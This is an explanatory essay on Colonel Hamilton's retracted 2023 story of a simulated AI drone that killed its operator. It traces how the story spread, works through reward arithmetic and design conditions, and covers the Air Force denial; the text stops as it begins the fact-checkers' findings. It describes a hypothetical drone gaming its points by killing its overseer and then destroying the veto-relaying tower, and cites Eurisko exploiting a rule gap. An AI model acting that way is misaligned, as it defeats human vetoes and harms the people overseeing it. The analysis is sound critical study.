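# The objection that Colonel Hamilton's "AI drone killed its operator" simulation was implausible as described

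## What did Colonel Hamilton say, and how did the story spread?

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the United States Air Force told a conference in London that a drone flown by artificial intelligence (AI) had killed its own operator in a simulation. In his account, the drone scored points for destroying missile sites. The operator sometimes forbade a strike, which kept the drone from scoring, so it killed the operator. When the designers penalized killing the operator, the drone destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's orders.

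The story reached a mass audience on 1 June. Commentators soon objected that it could have happened only if somebody had built the operator and the tower into the simulation as targets. On 2 June Hamilton said he had misspoken and called the story a thought experiment, meaning a scenario reasoned through but never run. Whether the objection holds depends on the details of the scenario, and nearly all the available details come from a few paragraphs in one article.

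### The colonel and the summit

Hamilton, call sign "Cinco", was the Air Force's chief of AI Test and Operations. He also commanded the 96th Operations Group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023). Much of the American work on autonomous aircraft takes place at Eglin. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was ...* reports that test teams there were flying the stealthy XQ-58A Valkyrie drone, and that Hamilton was directly involved in Project VENOM, a plan to fit six F-16 fighters with software that can fly them. He might well have seen a test like the one in the story, which partly explains why so many people believed it.

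The Royal Aeronautical Society, a British professional body for aerospace, held the conference, called the Future Combat Air and Space Capabilities Summit, at its London headquarters on 23 and 24 May. Just under 70 speakers addressed more than 200 delegates from the armed services, industry, universities and the press. Two of the Society's journalists, Tim Robinson and Stephen Bridgewater, wrote up the conference.

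Robinson and Bridgewater (2023), in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, covered topics from Swedish airfield dispersal to hypersonic missiles, and warned that they could offer only a snapshot. They gave Hamilton's talk a few paragraphs under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?", a reference to the machine intelligence that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. According to their summary, Hamilton discussed the benefits and hazards of autonomous weapons. He had worked on a system that takes over an F-16's controls to save the pilot from a crash, and he said pilots had resisted it. He also warned against relying too much on AI, because it is easy to trick. The War Zone's article quotes a 2022 interview in which he had already called AI "very brittle". He used the drone as an example of another hazard, that AI finds strategies nobody expected.

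### Whose words are they?

Robinson and Bridgewater told the first stage of the story twice, once in their own words and once in Hamilton's.

In their paraphrase, an AI-enabled drone in "one simulated test" had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile (SAM) sites, with a human making the final go or no-go decision. Training had "reinforced" destroying the SAM site as the preferred option. The AI then "decided" that the no-go orders were interfering with its "higher mission" and attacked the operator.

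Hamilton's version is more conversational and more useful for understanding how the scenario could have worked. "We were training it in simulation to identify and target a SAM threat," he began. The operator would approve the kill or, at times, veto it. The system "started realising" that it "got its points by killing that threat", so it killed the operator, who was keeping it from its objective.

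The second stage is known only from a quotation of Hamilton. He said "We trained the system" not to kill the operator, with the warning "You're gonna lose points if you do that". He said the drone then started destroying the communication tower that the operator used to call off the strikes.

Later writers did not separate Hamilton's words from those of the two journalists, Robinson and Bridgewater. Hamilton mentioned the points and used the word "realising". Robinson and Bridgewater wrote that the system "decided", and they added the "higher mission" and the remark about "highly unexpected strategies". They also chose the phrase "simulated test", but the claim behind it came from Hamilton. He said "We were training it in simulation" and "We trained the system", which describe something done by a team that included him. He said "It killed the operator" in the past tense, and his "at times"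 suggests many runs rather than one. The quoted words do not include "imagine" or "suppose", which would have marked the story as hypothetical.

Hamilton's words as printed, especially "we were training it", gave journalists good reason to think he was describing a real simulation. There is only weak evidence in the wording that he was describing an imagined one. The operator "would say yes" could refer to a hypothetical case as easily as to a habit, and the second stage of the story slips into the present tense ("what does it start doing?"), which people use to tell parables as well as memories.

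The two quotations that tell the story, however, total only about 125 words from a presentation that must have run to thousands, and no recording or transcript seems to be public. Hamilton could have called the example hypothetical in the sentence just before the first quotation, and Robinson and Bridgewater's article would read exactly the same.

### What kind of simulation?

"Simulation" also covers more in the armed forces than most civilians would guess. It can mean a tabletop wargame, in which officers sit around a map, some of them play the enemy, and an umpire rules on what each move achieves. It can also mean a live exercise, with real aircraft and pretend weapons, a "virtual" one, with real people in simulated cockpits, or a "constructive" one, in which software moves the forces on both sides. When the story broke, The War Zone's reporter could not tell which kind Hamilton meant,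 and wrote that the environment might have been "entirely virtual or semi-live/constructive".

Other talks at the same summit described two military uses of simulation. One covered Gladiator, a Royal Air Force facility that links flight simulators at different bases so that crews can train together. In another, Jason Jones of Matrix Games, which sells a professional edition of the computer wargame *Command: Modern Operations*, described Gamebreaker. This project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, pairs the game with an AI and runs it thousands or millions of times to look for the best mix of forces. Jones said that in one test the AI had explored 200 quadrillion game states. An audience that had just heard these talks would not have found it strange for an AI drone to practise in software.

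The difference matters a good deal to whether the story is believable. In a tabletop game, a person playing the drone can announce an attack on the operator, and the umpire can allow it even if nobody planned for the move. A software program, however, can do only what its programmers have given it some means of doing.

Hamilton's other words strongly suggest that he meant software. He described a system that was trained and that gained and lost points. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to repeat whatever earned it a high score.

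### How points would train a drone

In reinforcement learning, roughly, a program would fly the simulated drone. At each step it would receive a description of the situation, such as where the drone is, what its sensors show and what the operator has ordered, and it would pick one action. Its action set is everything the simulation lets it do, including everything it may fire at. The reward is the points that the designers' scoring rule gives for what happens.

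Early in training, the program chooses more or less at random. After each run, a training algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the choices in that run slightly more likely if it scored well, or less likely if it scored poorly. This process usually repeats many thousands of times.

In practice, "Hey don't kill the operator" would be a line in the scoring rule that subtracts points, not something anyone says to the program. The program also doesn't have to realise anything in the ordinary sense, because it is enough that in some runs the operator happened to die and the score came out higher.

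An example with invented numbers shows how the two stages fit together. Suppose there are five SAM sites worth 10 points each, and the operator vetoes two of the strikes. Suppose also that a veto locks the drone's weapon against that site, and that the drone may fire whenever no veto reaches it. (Hamilton's quoted words leave both points unclear.) A drone that leaves the operator alone scores 30 points, while one that kills the operator before any veto arrives can destroy all five sites and score 50. Training therefore pushes the drone towards killing the operator.

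Now the designers deduct 100 points for the operator's death. Killing the operator then scores minus 50, so leaving the operator alone, at 30, again scores higher. But destroying the tower also stops the vetoes, and it scores 50 because the scoring rule has no penalty for it. Training therefore shifts toward destroying the tower.

The story's arithmetic is consistent, which is probably why it sounded right to people who knew something about the field. But the arithmetic depends on "kill the operator" and "destroy the tower" being in the drone's action set, which the objectors would question.

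### From the Society's website to the headlines

According to Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force's 'rogue' AI took the world*, Robinson and Bridgewater's article went up on 26 May but drew little attention until 31 May, when people began posting screenshots of the Hamilton passage on social media. Many of the posts left out that the killing had happened in a simulation.

A Twitter user named Armand Domalewski helped spread the story with a post that drew on the Society's summary. 98.7 The River's *It Looks Like the Machines Are Already Taking Over* (2023), an item dated 1 June on the radio station's website, credits that post. Some details had changed by this third telling. The item's first sentence can be read as placing the attack at the London summit itself, and in the next the operator gives the drone its final go-ahead in advance.

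Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* includes another tweet, which hundreds of people shared. The tweet retells the story in five short sentences. It changes Hamilton's one operator to "the human operators" and his one tower to several, and it omits the word "simulation", though the word appears in the attached screenshot.

The story had reached online forums by the afternoon of 1 June. *Wild stuff from this year's Royal Aeronautical Future Combat meeting* (They sucked his brains out!, 2023), a MetaFilter post, quoted both stages of Hamilton's account and drew 96 comments. The first commenter wondered how the designers had forgotten the First Law of Robotics, Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not harm a human being. Within four minutes, two more readers had mentioned "Malak", a 2010 short story by Peter Watts. These readers treated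 the test as real and used fiction to make sense of it. Within the hour, commenters in the same thread were also raising doubts about the design.

News sites then picked up the story. Slashdot's same-day repost keeps Vice's original headline, *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator In USAF Simulated Test*. Channel 4's fact-checkers later wrote that the Vice article drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours on the Thursday evening. They quoted the headline with inverted commas around "Kills", which an editor may have added later. Fox News reported that the simulation itself killed the operator, and called the communication tower a "control tower". The web address of The War Zone's article still contains the words "went full terminator".

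Insider's headline was the mildest, since its drone only "tried" to attack, but the article was looser with the facts. Davis's *An AI-Powered Drone Tried to Attack Its Human Operator* opens with the drone's mission in quotation marks, followed by an instruction that the drone had supposedly added for itself, also in quotation marks: "And kill anyone who gets in your way." Neither line is in the Society's article. The added instruction is harmless enough as a dramatic flourish, but Hamilton had described a machine that collects points, not one that writes its own orders.

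The first version of The Guardian's *AI-controlled US military drone 'kills' its operator in simulated test* (2023) reported outright that the drone killed its operator. A revised version about an hour later said the drone had "decided to 'kill'" the operator, and changed "simulated test" in the opening line to "virtual test". The added quotation marks were an improvement, but "virtual" was a guess, because nothing in Robinson and Bridgewater's text shows what sort of simulation Hamilton meant. Both versions also attributed the phrase "highly unexpected strategies to achieve its goal" to Hamilton, although it was Robinson and Bridgewater's own.

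The story's timing probably helped it spread. Earlier that week, the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI laboratories had signed a public statement that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DroneDJ (2023), a drone news site, began its account of the Hamilton story with that warning. The War Zone's reporter cited a March open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, had warned of "profound risks to society and humanity". Nobody has measured how much of the attention came from these warnings, but Hamilton's story added an officer's concrete example of an AI turning on its handler, which the week's news had lacked.

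Defense News, a sister publication of Air Force Times, asked the 96th Test Wing for Hamilton that Thursday and was told he was unavailable for comment. The Guardian published its first version without a reply from either the Society or the Air Force. Anyone who wanted to challenge the story that afternoon had the same 125 words to work from as the people spreading it.

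## What would a simulation need to contain for the drone to attack its operator?

In comment threads and news articles, Hamilton's critics mostly asked questions, such as why anyone would include the operator in a simulation as something the drone could shoot, and why shooting the operator would help the drone. Each question identifies something the simulation would have to contain for the drone to attack its operator as Hamilton described.

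1. The operator and the tower exist as objects that weapons can destroy. Otherwise there is nothing to hit.
2. The drone's action set includes firing on them. A drone that can choose only among SAM sites will never attack anything else, however many points it would gain.
3. The veto travels through the operator and the tower, so that destroying either one stops it. If the software passes vetoes straight to the drone, they keep arriving after the operator's death.
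4. A veto that arrives physically blocks the shot. Otherwise the drone could ignore it, hit the site and collect the points.
5. The drone has permission by default, meaning that it may fire unless a veto reaches it. If each strike needs a "yes", a dead operator means no more strikes.
6. Sites that the operator wanted to spare still earn points. Otherwise silencing the operator gains nothing.
7. Losses on the drone's own side cost fewer points than the extra strikes bring in.
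8. The drone tries such shots often enough in training for the algorithm to pick up that they pay.

The documented critics are mostly journalists and pseudonymous commenters, not named machine-learning researchers. Many of the comments are undated, and some came after the Air Force's denial. The critics' credentials matter less than usual because anyone can check most of the argument with arithmetic.

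### An illustration in points

A larger version of the earlier example, again with invented numbers, has ten SAM sites worth 10 points each, and the operator vetoes four of the strikes. The drone has plenty of missiles and never misses.

| What the drone does | Rules in force | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys every veto | Permission by default | 60 |
| Kills the operator first | Permission by default, 30-point penalty | 70 |
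| Kills the operator first | Permission by default, 50-point penalty | 50 |
| Destroys the tower first | Permission by default, no penalty for the tower | 100 |
| Kills the operator first | Every strike needs a "yes" | 0, less any penalty |
| Kills the operator first | The four sites earn nothing, even if no veto arrives | 60, less any penalty |

If strikes are permitted by default, a drone that kills its operator scores 100 points minus the penalty. The penalty must be under 40 points, the value of the four vetoed sites, for this to exceed the score for obeying. A Slashdot commenter gave the same condition in general form: the points for all targets, minus the penalty for the operator's death, must exceed the points for the approved targets.

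The break-even penalty therefore depends on how often the operator vetoes strikes. If the operator vetoed eight strikes instead of four, only a penalty above 80 would make killing the operator lower the drone's score. An operator who never vetoed a strike would be safe without any penalty. The attack also has to come early, because a drone that waits until the operator has made two of the four vetoes gains only 20 points from the attack.

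The simulation would also need to give the drone more missiles than it has permission to use. A drone with only six missiles can fire all of them at the six approved sites and score 60. If it fires one at the operator, it has five left and scores 50 at best.

### What an ordinary combat simulator already contains

In a MetaFilter thread started on 1 June, a commenter called justkevin doubted that the attack could have happened unless somebody had designed the simulation to test for it. justkevin asked why anyone would have programmed the loss of the tower to cut off the signal. Another reader replied that nothing in an AI system is coded, but this confuses the drone's AI with the simulation it trains in. The drone learns its behaviour through training, but the simulation is ordinary software, and somebody has to write what happens in it when a missile hits a tower.

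A third commenter, leotrotsky, asked why the operator was an available target at all, and compared this to a chess program with an option to "stab your opponent".

The best reply, from pulposus in the same thread, was that a simulated battle has to let the drone's own side suffer losses, because the enemy will try to inflict them. It may also have to allow for friendly fire, because a badly aimed missile can hit the wrong target. On this view, the operator and the tower can be destroyed because everything on the map can be, so nobody needs to have planned for a drone that attacks its own side.

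The Air Force had already trained an AI with a scoring rule that covered losses on its own side. Fortune (2020) described ARTUMu, a program the service developed to work the radar of a U-2 spy plane. It was built on MuZero, a DeepMind algorithm that learns games without being given the rules. ARTUMu gained points for finding enemy targets and lost them if the enemy shot down the U-2 in the simulation. This only partly supports pulposus. The losses came from enemy fire, and in the game as Fortune described it, the AI worked a radar, which gave it no way to attack its own side. The designers also subtracted points for a loss on their own side, which Hamilton's team supposedly forgot to do.

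A simulation can also inherit unwanted abilities from reused code. One Slashdot commenter guessed that the Air Force had used an existing simulator that included operators and towers. On MetaFilter, a user named credulous said the story sounded like an old anecdote in which Australian programmers needed kangaroos for a helicopter simulator and reused the code for infantry soldiers. When a helicopter flew low over the kangaroos, they scattered, ducked behind a hill and fired Stinger anti-aircraft missiles at it.

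Snopes' *Shoot Me Kangaroo Down, Sport* judged the gist of the kangaroo story correct but some of the details invented or exaggerated for comic effect. The story came from Anne-Marie Grisogono, who headed the land-operations simulation division of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation. *Australian virtual reality kanga-rues the day* reprints a correction in which she says it was part of a talk on defence simulation at a science festival in Canberra.

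The kangaroo simulation is a useful precedent because kangaroos can end up shooting if programmers forget to remove that ability. Similarly, a hurried programmer might represent the operator as a generic ground unit, which missiles can destroy, and give the drone the full target list of a generic strike aircraft.

The tower is even easier to explain. Forever Wars' *The Three Laws of Robotics Will Be Violated Like All Other Laws* pointed out that hitting communications is good tactics against air defences, since attackers like to disrupt the enemy's signals before they bomb. Designers of a simulator for such missions would have good reason to include towers, and to make the loss of a tower cut off whoever relied on it. If both sides' towers ran on the same code, destroying the drone's own tower would have the same effect.

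So it is easy to believe that the simulation included the operator and the tower and that missiles could destroy them. It is less clear that the drone could fire on them. Even if enemy missiles could hit the tower, a designer who wanted a SAM hunter could have let the drone target only SAM sites. Still, real projects do take shortcuts like borrowing a simulator with a broad target list.

Some critics found it odd that the drone would know where its orders came from. In a comment on the Jabberwocking blog post *When AI goes rogue*, Coby Beck asked how the drone's algorithm could even know what a communications tower is, let alone that it relays the operator's answer. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the drone doesn't have to understand what a tower is or "realise" anything about its operator. It is enough that its score tends to rise after it fires at a tower. A reply in The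 Motte's *AI and the military* also noted that a drone facing enemy jamming would probably use directional radio, so it would have to track where its legitimate transmitters were.

The link between the operator's death and the veto is less likely to arise by accident. No person could take part in thousands of training runs, so the "operator" would almost certainly be a short script that issues vetoes according to some rule. The figure on the map that missiles can hit would be a separate piece of software, and killing it would stop the vetoes only if somebody had connected the two. Borrowed code might already include such a connection for a tower, since towers exist to relay messages, but it is much less likely to include one for a veto script that the team had to write for this project.

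### The trouble with the veto

The objections about the veto are stronger than those about the tower, and the appeal to ordinary combat simulation barely touches them.

If the drone is free to disobey, it doesn't need to silence the operator, because it can hit the vetoed site anyway. Coby Beck, a commenter on Jabberwocking, asked why a drone that can "decide" to kill its operator can't just decide not to ask for permission. Another commenter there, mmcgowan1, was puzzled that the drone in the story kills the operator without permission when it could have destroyed enemy missile sites without permission.

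The veto may have physically locked the weapon against that site, but then the designers knew how to build a lock and didn't use one to protect the operator. The War Zone asked why the drone would merely "lose points" for attacking friendly forces when geofencing, a software boundary around a protected area, could have ruled out such attacks. Francisco Pires raised much the same point in Tom's Hardware's *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator* (2023), and also wondered whether the operator had approved the strike on himself. Pyry, on MetaFilter, found it odd that the drone must get permission to attack enemies but not to attack friends.

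The Slashdot commenter who wrote out the inequality found a way around this. Suppose a veto only cancels the points for that site. The drone can still fire on a vetoed site but earns nothing for it, and if no veto arrives, the site keeps its full value. The drone then gains exactly as much as before by silencing the operator, and nobody has to have built a lock for one target and forgotten it for another. The fourth condition on the list is therefore a little too strict, because a veto that arrives only has to deprive the drone of the points, whether by cancelling them or by blocking the shot.

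The last condition, permission by default, is the hardest to reconcile with the story as told. A commenter on Boing Boing argued that if the drone needs the operator's approval to kill, killing the operator ensures it never gets that approval, so the story makes sense only if the drone may fire unless the operator says no. The commenter called such a system "fail-deadly", the opposite of fail-safe. On MetaFilter, smelendez wrote that the military usually says it wants drones to ground themselves until human input returns. The War Zone noted that American policy keeps a human in the loop for decisions about lethal force, and asked whether the drone had somehow rewritten its own parameters.

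Hamilton's wording leaves it largely unclear whether the drone had to wait for approval or could strike unless told not to, because his operator both approves strikes and forbids them. Robinson and Bridgewater's phrase "final go/no go" sounds more like a system that waits for an answer.

Another Boing Boing commenter proposed a version that makes the story plausible. The operator first approves a target and later tries to call off the strike. With the numbers above, the operator approves all ten sites at the start and then withdraws four approvals. A drone that kills the operator before the approvals scores nothing, but one that does so between the approvals and the withdrawals can hit all ten sites and score 100, less any penalty. The arrangement is sensible, since commanders do approve missions in advance and recall them, and it fits Hamilton's account of a tower that the operator uses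 to stop the drone. But the drone still has permission by default from the moment of approval, and the quoted words don't describe such a sequence.

A designer could also have a decent reason to let the drone strike when it receives no reply from its operator. A drone sent against air defences will probably face jamming, and one that aborts whenever it loses contact is easy to defeat. That makes the condition less bizarre than the critics supposed. But it is still a deliberate choice about when a machine may kill, and a designer wouldn't add it unknowingly by reusing someone else's code.

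### Would the points have worked out?

Several people on Slashdot suggested an easy fix: giving the drone no points for disobeying. This would work only if the scoring program checked what the operator wanted, not just which vetoes had reached the drone. As one reply explained, a dead operator can't issue a "no", so a drone that kills the operator never disobeys an order and still gets full points. A competent programmer could make the mistake of checking only the vetoes, because both rules give the same scores in every run where the operator survives.

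There is also a precedent for a simulation that gives little or no penalty for losses on the drone's own side. Scanalyst's *AI in the Military* (2023), a forum discussion, describes Eurisko, a problem-solving program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that won a tournament of a space-fleet game in 1981. For 1982 the organisers changed the rules to force players to include and defend expensive conventional warships. Eurisko found that no rule penalised a fleet for destroying its own ships, so it blew up the compulsory warships as soon as the battle began and won again. Eurisko worked with rules of thumb and was not trained on points in the way Hamilton described. But the rules had the same kind of gap, and the organisers left it open even though they were trying to stop Eurisko.

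The drone would still have to discover that attacking its operator raises its score. On MetaFilter, smelendez suggested that it might have started out with essentially random moves, including bombing friendly targets. If the drone picks its first target at random from a menu of ten sites, one operator and one tower, it will fire on the operator first in about one run in twelve, or hundreds of times in a few thousand runs. If it instead has to steer across a large map and aim at coordinates, it might almost never hit the operator by chance. A menu therefore makes the discovery easier, but somebody would have had to include the operator as a possible target.

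A penalty for killing the operator would make it harder for the drone to discover the attack than the simple sum suggests. A beginner that hits only one site in ten would earn 6 points on average by obeying and 10 with the operator dead, a gain of 4 points compared with 40 for an expert. With a penalty of 20, killing the operator would still gain the expert 20 points, but the beginner would lose 16, so early training would teach the drone to leave the operator alone. To learn that the attack had become worthwhile, it would have to try it again once it was a good shot, after plenty of practice at avoiding it. This problem mostly doesn't apply to Hamilton's story, because neither attack carried a penalty when the drone first made it.

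### Impossible, or just incompetent?

Some people who agreed that the design was terrible concluded that the event had not happened as told. A Slashdot commenter argued that the story was hard to believe because the scientists would have to be "incredibly incompetent" to get such a result, which any undergraduate could avoid.

Others believed the story and blamed the designers. On MetaFilter, BlackLeotardFront called the project "beyond amateur hour" and described it as a people problem rather than an AI problem. In the same thread, riotnrrd said the team had made a "rookie error" by setting little or no penalty for destroying its own side's equipment, and that the algorithm had found the best way to score.

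The second reading concedes too much. A missing penalty explains why the drone would lose no points for attacking its operator, but not why the attack would help it. For that, the team must also have made the operator destructible, made the veto depend on the operator, and allowed the drone to strike whenever it received no veto. The team would have had to build these features into the simulation, so forgetting a penalty doesn't account for them. It must also have forgotten the penalty twice, first for killing the operator and then for destroying the communication tower.

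BlackLeotardFront was also wrong to say that nobody except the Air Force's stragglers still used training of this "elementary" kind. Fortune's account has the Air Force using a points game in 2020 with an algorithm that DeepMind had made public only the year before. And the repairs are less obvious than the insults implied. One Slashdot commenter drew up a better scoring rule:

- 100 points for a destroyed target
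- 50 points more if the operator had approved it
- 100 points for accepting a refusal
- minus 100 for hitting a forbidden target
- minus 200 for killing the operator

In the ten-site example, the drone now scores 1,300 for obeying and only 800 for killing the operator, so attacking no longer earns the higher score. But another commenter pointed out that a drone rewarded for obedience would earn points whenever the operator rejected a target, so it would learn to flag every grain of dust as a target.

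The first reading is stronger, though "not as told" allows for a smaller event. Perhaps, as the user credulous suggested on MetaFilter, the colonel was attributing intention to a simulation bug. For a half-trained drone to fire on its operator by mistake, the simulation would need only an operator the drone could hit. It wouldn't need to let the drone fire by default, or to end the veto when the operator died. No evidence points to such an event, but it would be far easier to produce than the one Hamilton described.

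The conditions would also all hold if somebody had built the simulation to see whether a drone would turn on its operator. Justkevin's original comment allowed for this, and a Slashdot commenter similarly defended the programmers by saying they were identifying which fail-safes the real system would need. In such a test, the designers would have included the destructible operator, the fragile veto and the permissive firing rule on purpose. The drone might still find the attack faster than they expected, but they could hardly call the attack unexpected, because they would have designed the simulation to allow it.

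## Did the objections lead to the retraction?

Hamilton withdrew his story less than a day after the first objections appeared on MetaFilter, so the objections could have led to the retraction. But none of the public statements from Hamilton, the Air Force or the Royal Aeronautical Society mentions the technical criticism. A simpler explanation is that he withdrew the story because journalists asked the Air Force whether it was true.

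### The order of events

The time stamps use several time zones, so the times below are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which in June is one hour behind London and four hours ahead of New York.

The earliest design objection with a usable time stamp is justkevin's, in a MetaFilter thread started by the user "They sucked his brains out!". The site dates the comment 2:50 PM on 1 June. When flabdablet (2013) asked MetaFilter to change its time stamps, in *Plenty of good grazing come Spring and Autumn*, the staff replied that all posts and comments were in Pacific Time, including daylight saving. If that was still true in 2023, justkevin posted the comment at 21:50 UTC.

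Vice's article was online before that. Birdwatch Archive (2023), a collection of the notes that Twitter users write to add context to tweets, includes a note that links to the article. The note's ID number encodes the time it was written, 21:23 UTC, and a user rated it as helpful at 23:26.

Vice logged three updates to the article without giving a time zone. The table treats the times as New York time because Vice's head office was there. If its editors were using Pacific Time, each update came three hours later, but the Air Force's denial still came before Hamilton's correction.

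| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 June, 20:57 | A user posts Hamilton's story on MetaFilter |
| 1 June, by 21:23 | Vice's article is online |
| 1 June, 21:50 | Justkevin questions the simulation's design |
| 1 June, 23:38 | Another MetaFilter user predicts a "round of debunking articles" |
| 2 June, probably 00:37 | Vice puts quotation marks around "Kills" in its headline |
| 2 June, probably 04:55 | Vice changes its article and headline because the Air Force has denied the story to Insider |
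| 2 June, 05:28 | A Twitter user quotes the denial in a note |
| 2 June, probably 11:30 | Vice changes them again because the Society has sent it Hamilton's correction |

The exact time Insider published the denial is missing. Vice didn't mention the denial in its 00:37 update but did in its 04:55 one, so Insider probably published it between the two. It was certainly out by 05:28, the time of the note in Birdwatch Archive. That puts the denial three to eight hours after justkevin's comment.

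Justkevin may not have been the first to object. People had been sharing screenshots on Twitter since 31 May, and one of them could easily have made the same point earlier. The objections came before the denial and the correction, but so did a lot of other attention to the story.

### What the Air Force and Hamilton said

Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, told Insider that the service "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations" and that the colonel's comments "were taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal".

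"Anecdotal" was an odd word to use, since an anecdote is usually a story about something that happened. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* put it in quotation marks. Stefanek kept the remark about context in her fuller statement to Vice and others, but added a clearer sentence: "This was a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation." Navy Times, which ran the same article as its sister publication Air Force Times, dates that version to 2 June. She may have borrowed the phrase from Hamilton's correction, which came out the same day, but the time stamps are not precise enough to show who used it first.

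The Society published Hamilton's correction by adding it to Robinson and Bridgewater's article. According to the Society, he admitted he "mis-spoke" and said the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military, based on plausible scenarios. He also said the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated".

Stefanek and Hamilton agreed that no simulation took place, but they gave different accounts of what went wrong. Stefanek said Hamilton's remarks were taken out of context, which would make the mistake the journalists', while Hamilton said he "mis-spoke", which would make it his own. The difference bears on whether he called the example hypothetical in a sentence that Robinson and Bridgewater left out. Stefanek's account fits that possibility well, but Hamilton's doesn't, because he would have had nothing to take back if he had labelled the example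 properly. He might have been sparing his hosts embarrassment, but the simplest reading is that he told the story as if it had happened.

Vice reported that, before the correction, the Royal Aeronautical Society had said Hamilton was describing a "simulated test" with points for killing simulated targets, not a live test. So his hosts, too, had apparently understood him to be describing a simulation.

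Hamilton only partly retracted his account. "We've never run that experiment," he said, "nor would we need to" in order to see that this was "a plausible outcome". He didn't say that the operator could never have been a target, or that a drone waiting for permission gains nothing by killing the person who grants it. Stratton and Kehrt also noticed, in a later investigation of military AI for the news site The War Horse, that his comments did not rule out the scenario.

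Hamilton withdrew the claim that the event had happened but still called it a "plausible outcome." The design objection disputes that it could happen as much as that it did, so it probably didn't change his mind. The criticism may have embarrassed him into a correction without persuading him, but nothing he said suggests that.

### Did technical criticism play a part?

Reporters who described the retraction tied it to publicity. DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023) says the service clarified the matter "after media reported on his statements". Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* likewise says the Air Force walked the story back after several outlets had run it. The timing alone doesn't show that either the publicity or the objections caused the retraction. But the Air Force is known to have been aware of the publicity,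 because reporters kept asking it for comment. Vice tried the 96th Test Wing, the Air Force's AI Accelerator and the Society. The Guardian, Defense News and The War Zone also made enquiries, and Insider got the answer. Nobody has shown that Hamilton or the press office read any of the technical criticism.

Hamilton himself also prompted the Society's correction. The War Zone reported that he had contacted the Society directly, and Aviacionline's *USAF official denies that AI-controlled drone has turned against its human operator* reported that he had contacted its magazine, *AEROSPACE*. Tim Robinson, the magazine's editor-in-chief, publicised the correction on Twitter, so he may be the source of both reports. Neither gives Hamilton's reason for getting in touch, but it was probably that the Air Force had already denied the story. The denial meant that a serving colonel's published words contradicted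 his own service, and he needed to fix that whether or not anyone had found fault with the simulation's design.

Later remarks that would change this account are hard to find. Hamilton discussed AI in an interview on *At Altitude*, an Air Force podcast from Airman Magazine. The magazine's written summary covers ethics, collaboration and workforce training, but doesn't mention the drone. That omission is weak evidence, since the summary is only a few sentences long and an AI app wrote it. The messages that Hamilton, the press office and the Society exchanged that night would probably settle the question, but nobody seems to have published them.

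The objections may have mattered indirectly, by making reporters suspicious enough to ask about the test. The best evidence for this is The War Zone, whose reporter questioned the test's design in print and asked the Air Force for more information. But the article presented the test as real, and the reporter wanted to know when it had taken place and in what kind of simulator. The Air Force had also answered Insider before it answered The War Zone.

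The claim looks weaker elsewhere. Insider's article raised no doubts about the design and embellished the story. The Guardian asked for comment, but reporters routinely do that even for stories they believe, and it reported as fact that the drone had killed its operator. Vice wrote that the Air Force units hadn't immediately replied. Reporters typically write that when an article first goes up, and Vice's was up before justkevin commented, so at least one newsroom had probably contacted the Air Force before the first objection with a known time.

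Some doubters on Twitter instead suspected that by "simulation" Hamilton meant only a hypothetical scenario, not software. His correction fits their guess much better than it fits the complaints about targets and vetoes.

Even if nobody had objected, large news sites would still have been reporting that evening, on a named officer's authority, that an Air Force AI had killed its operator in a test. If that was false, the Air Force would have had good reason to say so, and reporters were already asking. The objections may have sped up the retraction or strengthened somebody's doubts, but they aren't needed to explain it.

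### How far can the denial be trusted?

When the denial first came out, The War Zone's reporter wasn't sure it settled much, because the press office at headquarters might not know about a "relatively obscure test at Eglin", especially one run entirely on computers. The reporter had also asked the 96th Test Wing, which was more likely to know, but had not heard back.

Hamilton's correction removes most of this worry. He held posts at Eglin and in AI testing, so if anyone knew about a small test there, he would have. But he also had the most to gain from ending the story.

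The denial and the correction also may not be independent evidence. Stefanek's office answered within hours, on a Thursday night, which was hardly enough time to search every simulation log in the Air Force. Nobody has said how the office checked, but the obvious way was to ask Hamilton. If it did, both statements rest on his word.

The wording of the denials also leaves some room for doubt. Stefanek denied "such" simulations, and Hamilton said that the service had not tested weaponised AI "in this way". They had to qualify their statements because the Air Force does train AI in simulation, as it did with the program that operated a U-2's radar. But a determined sceptic could ask whether the denials cover a somewhat different test, such as one in which a half-trained drone once fired on its own side by accident.

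Stefanek's denial also covered only what the Department of the Air Force had conducted. A contractor or a university could have run something similar, and Hamilton could have heard about it and retold it with "we". His correction does place the source of the story outside the military, but it describes that source as a thought experiment and the example as hypothetical. The contractor theory therefore requires his correction to be wrong too. There is no positive evidence for the theory, and it is worth keeping in mind only because the denial doesn't cover it.

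Hamilton didn't name the person who thought of the scenario, at least in the words that the Society published, and reporters were soon confused about its source. A photo caption in Navy Times described the thought experiment as coming "from the service", although he had said it came from outside. Vice compared the story to the Paperclip Maximizer, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 scenario in which a powerful AI told to make paperclips removes anyone who gets in its way. The two are similar, but Bostrom's scenario has no missile sites, veto or tower, and Vice didn't suggest that Hamilton had got the story from Bostrom. He may have heard a military version from somebody, or made one up from general ideas of this kind.

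If the story's author were identified, that person could confirm that it began as a hypothetical and explain whether the imagined drone needed approval before each strike or could fire unless someone objected. Without an identified author, Hamilton's account of the story's origin is as hard to check as the story itself.

### What the fact-checkers concluded

Four fact-checking teams looked into the story in the following days and reached the same conclusion, though some stated it more firmly than others.

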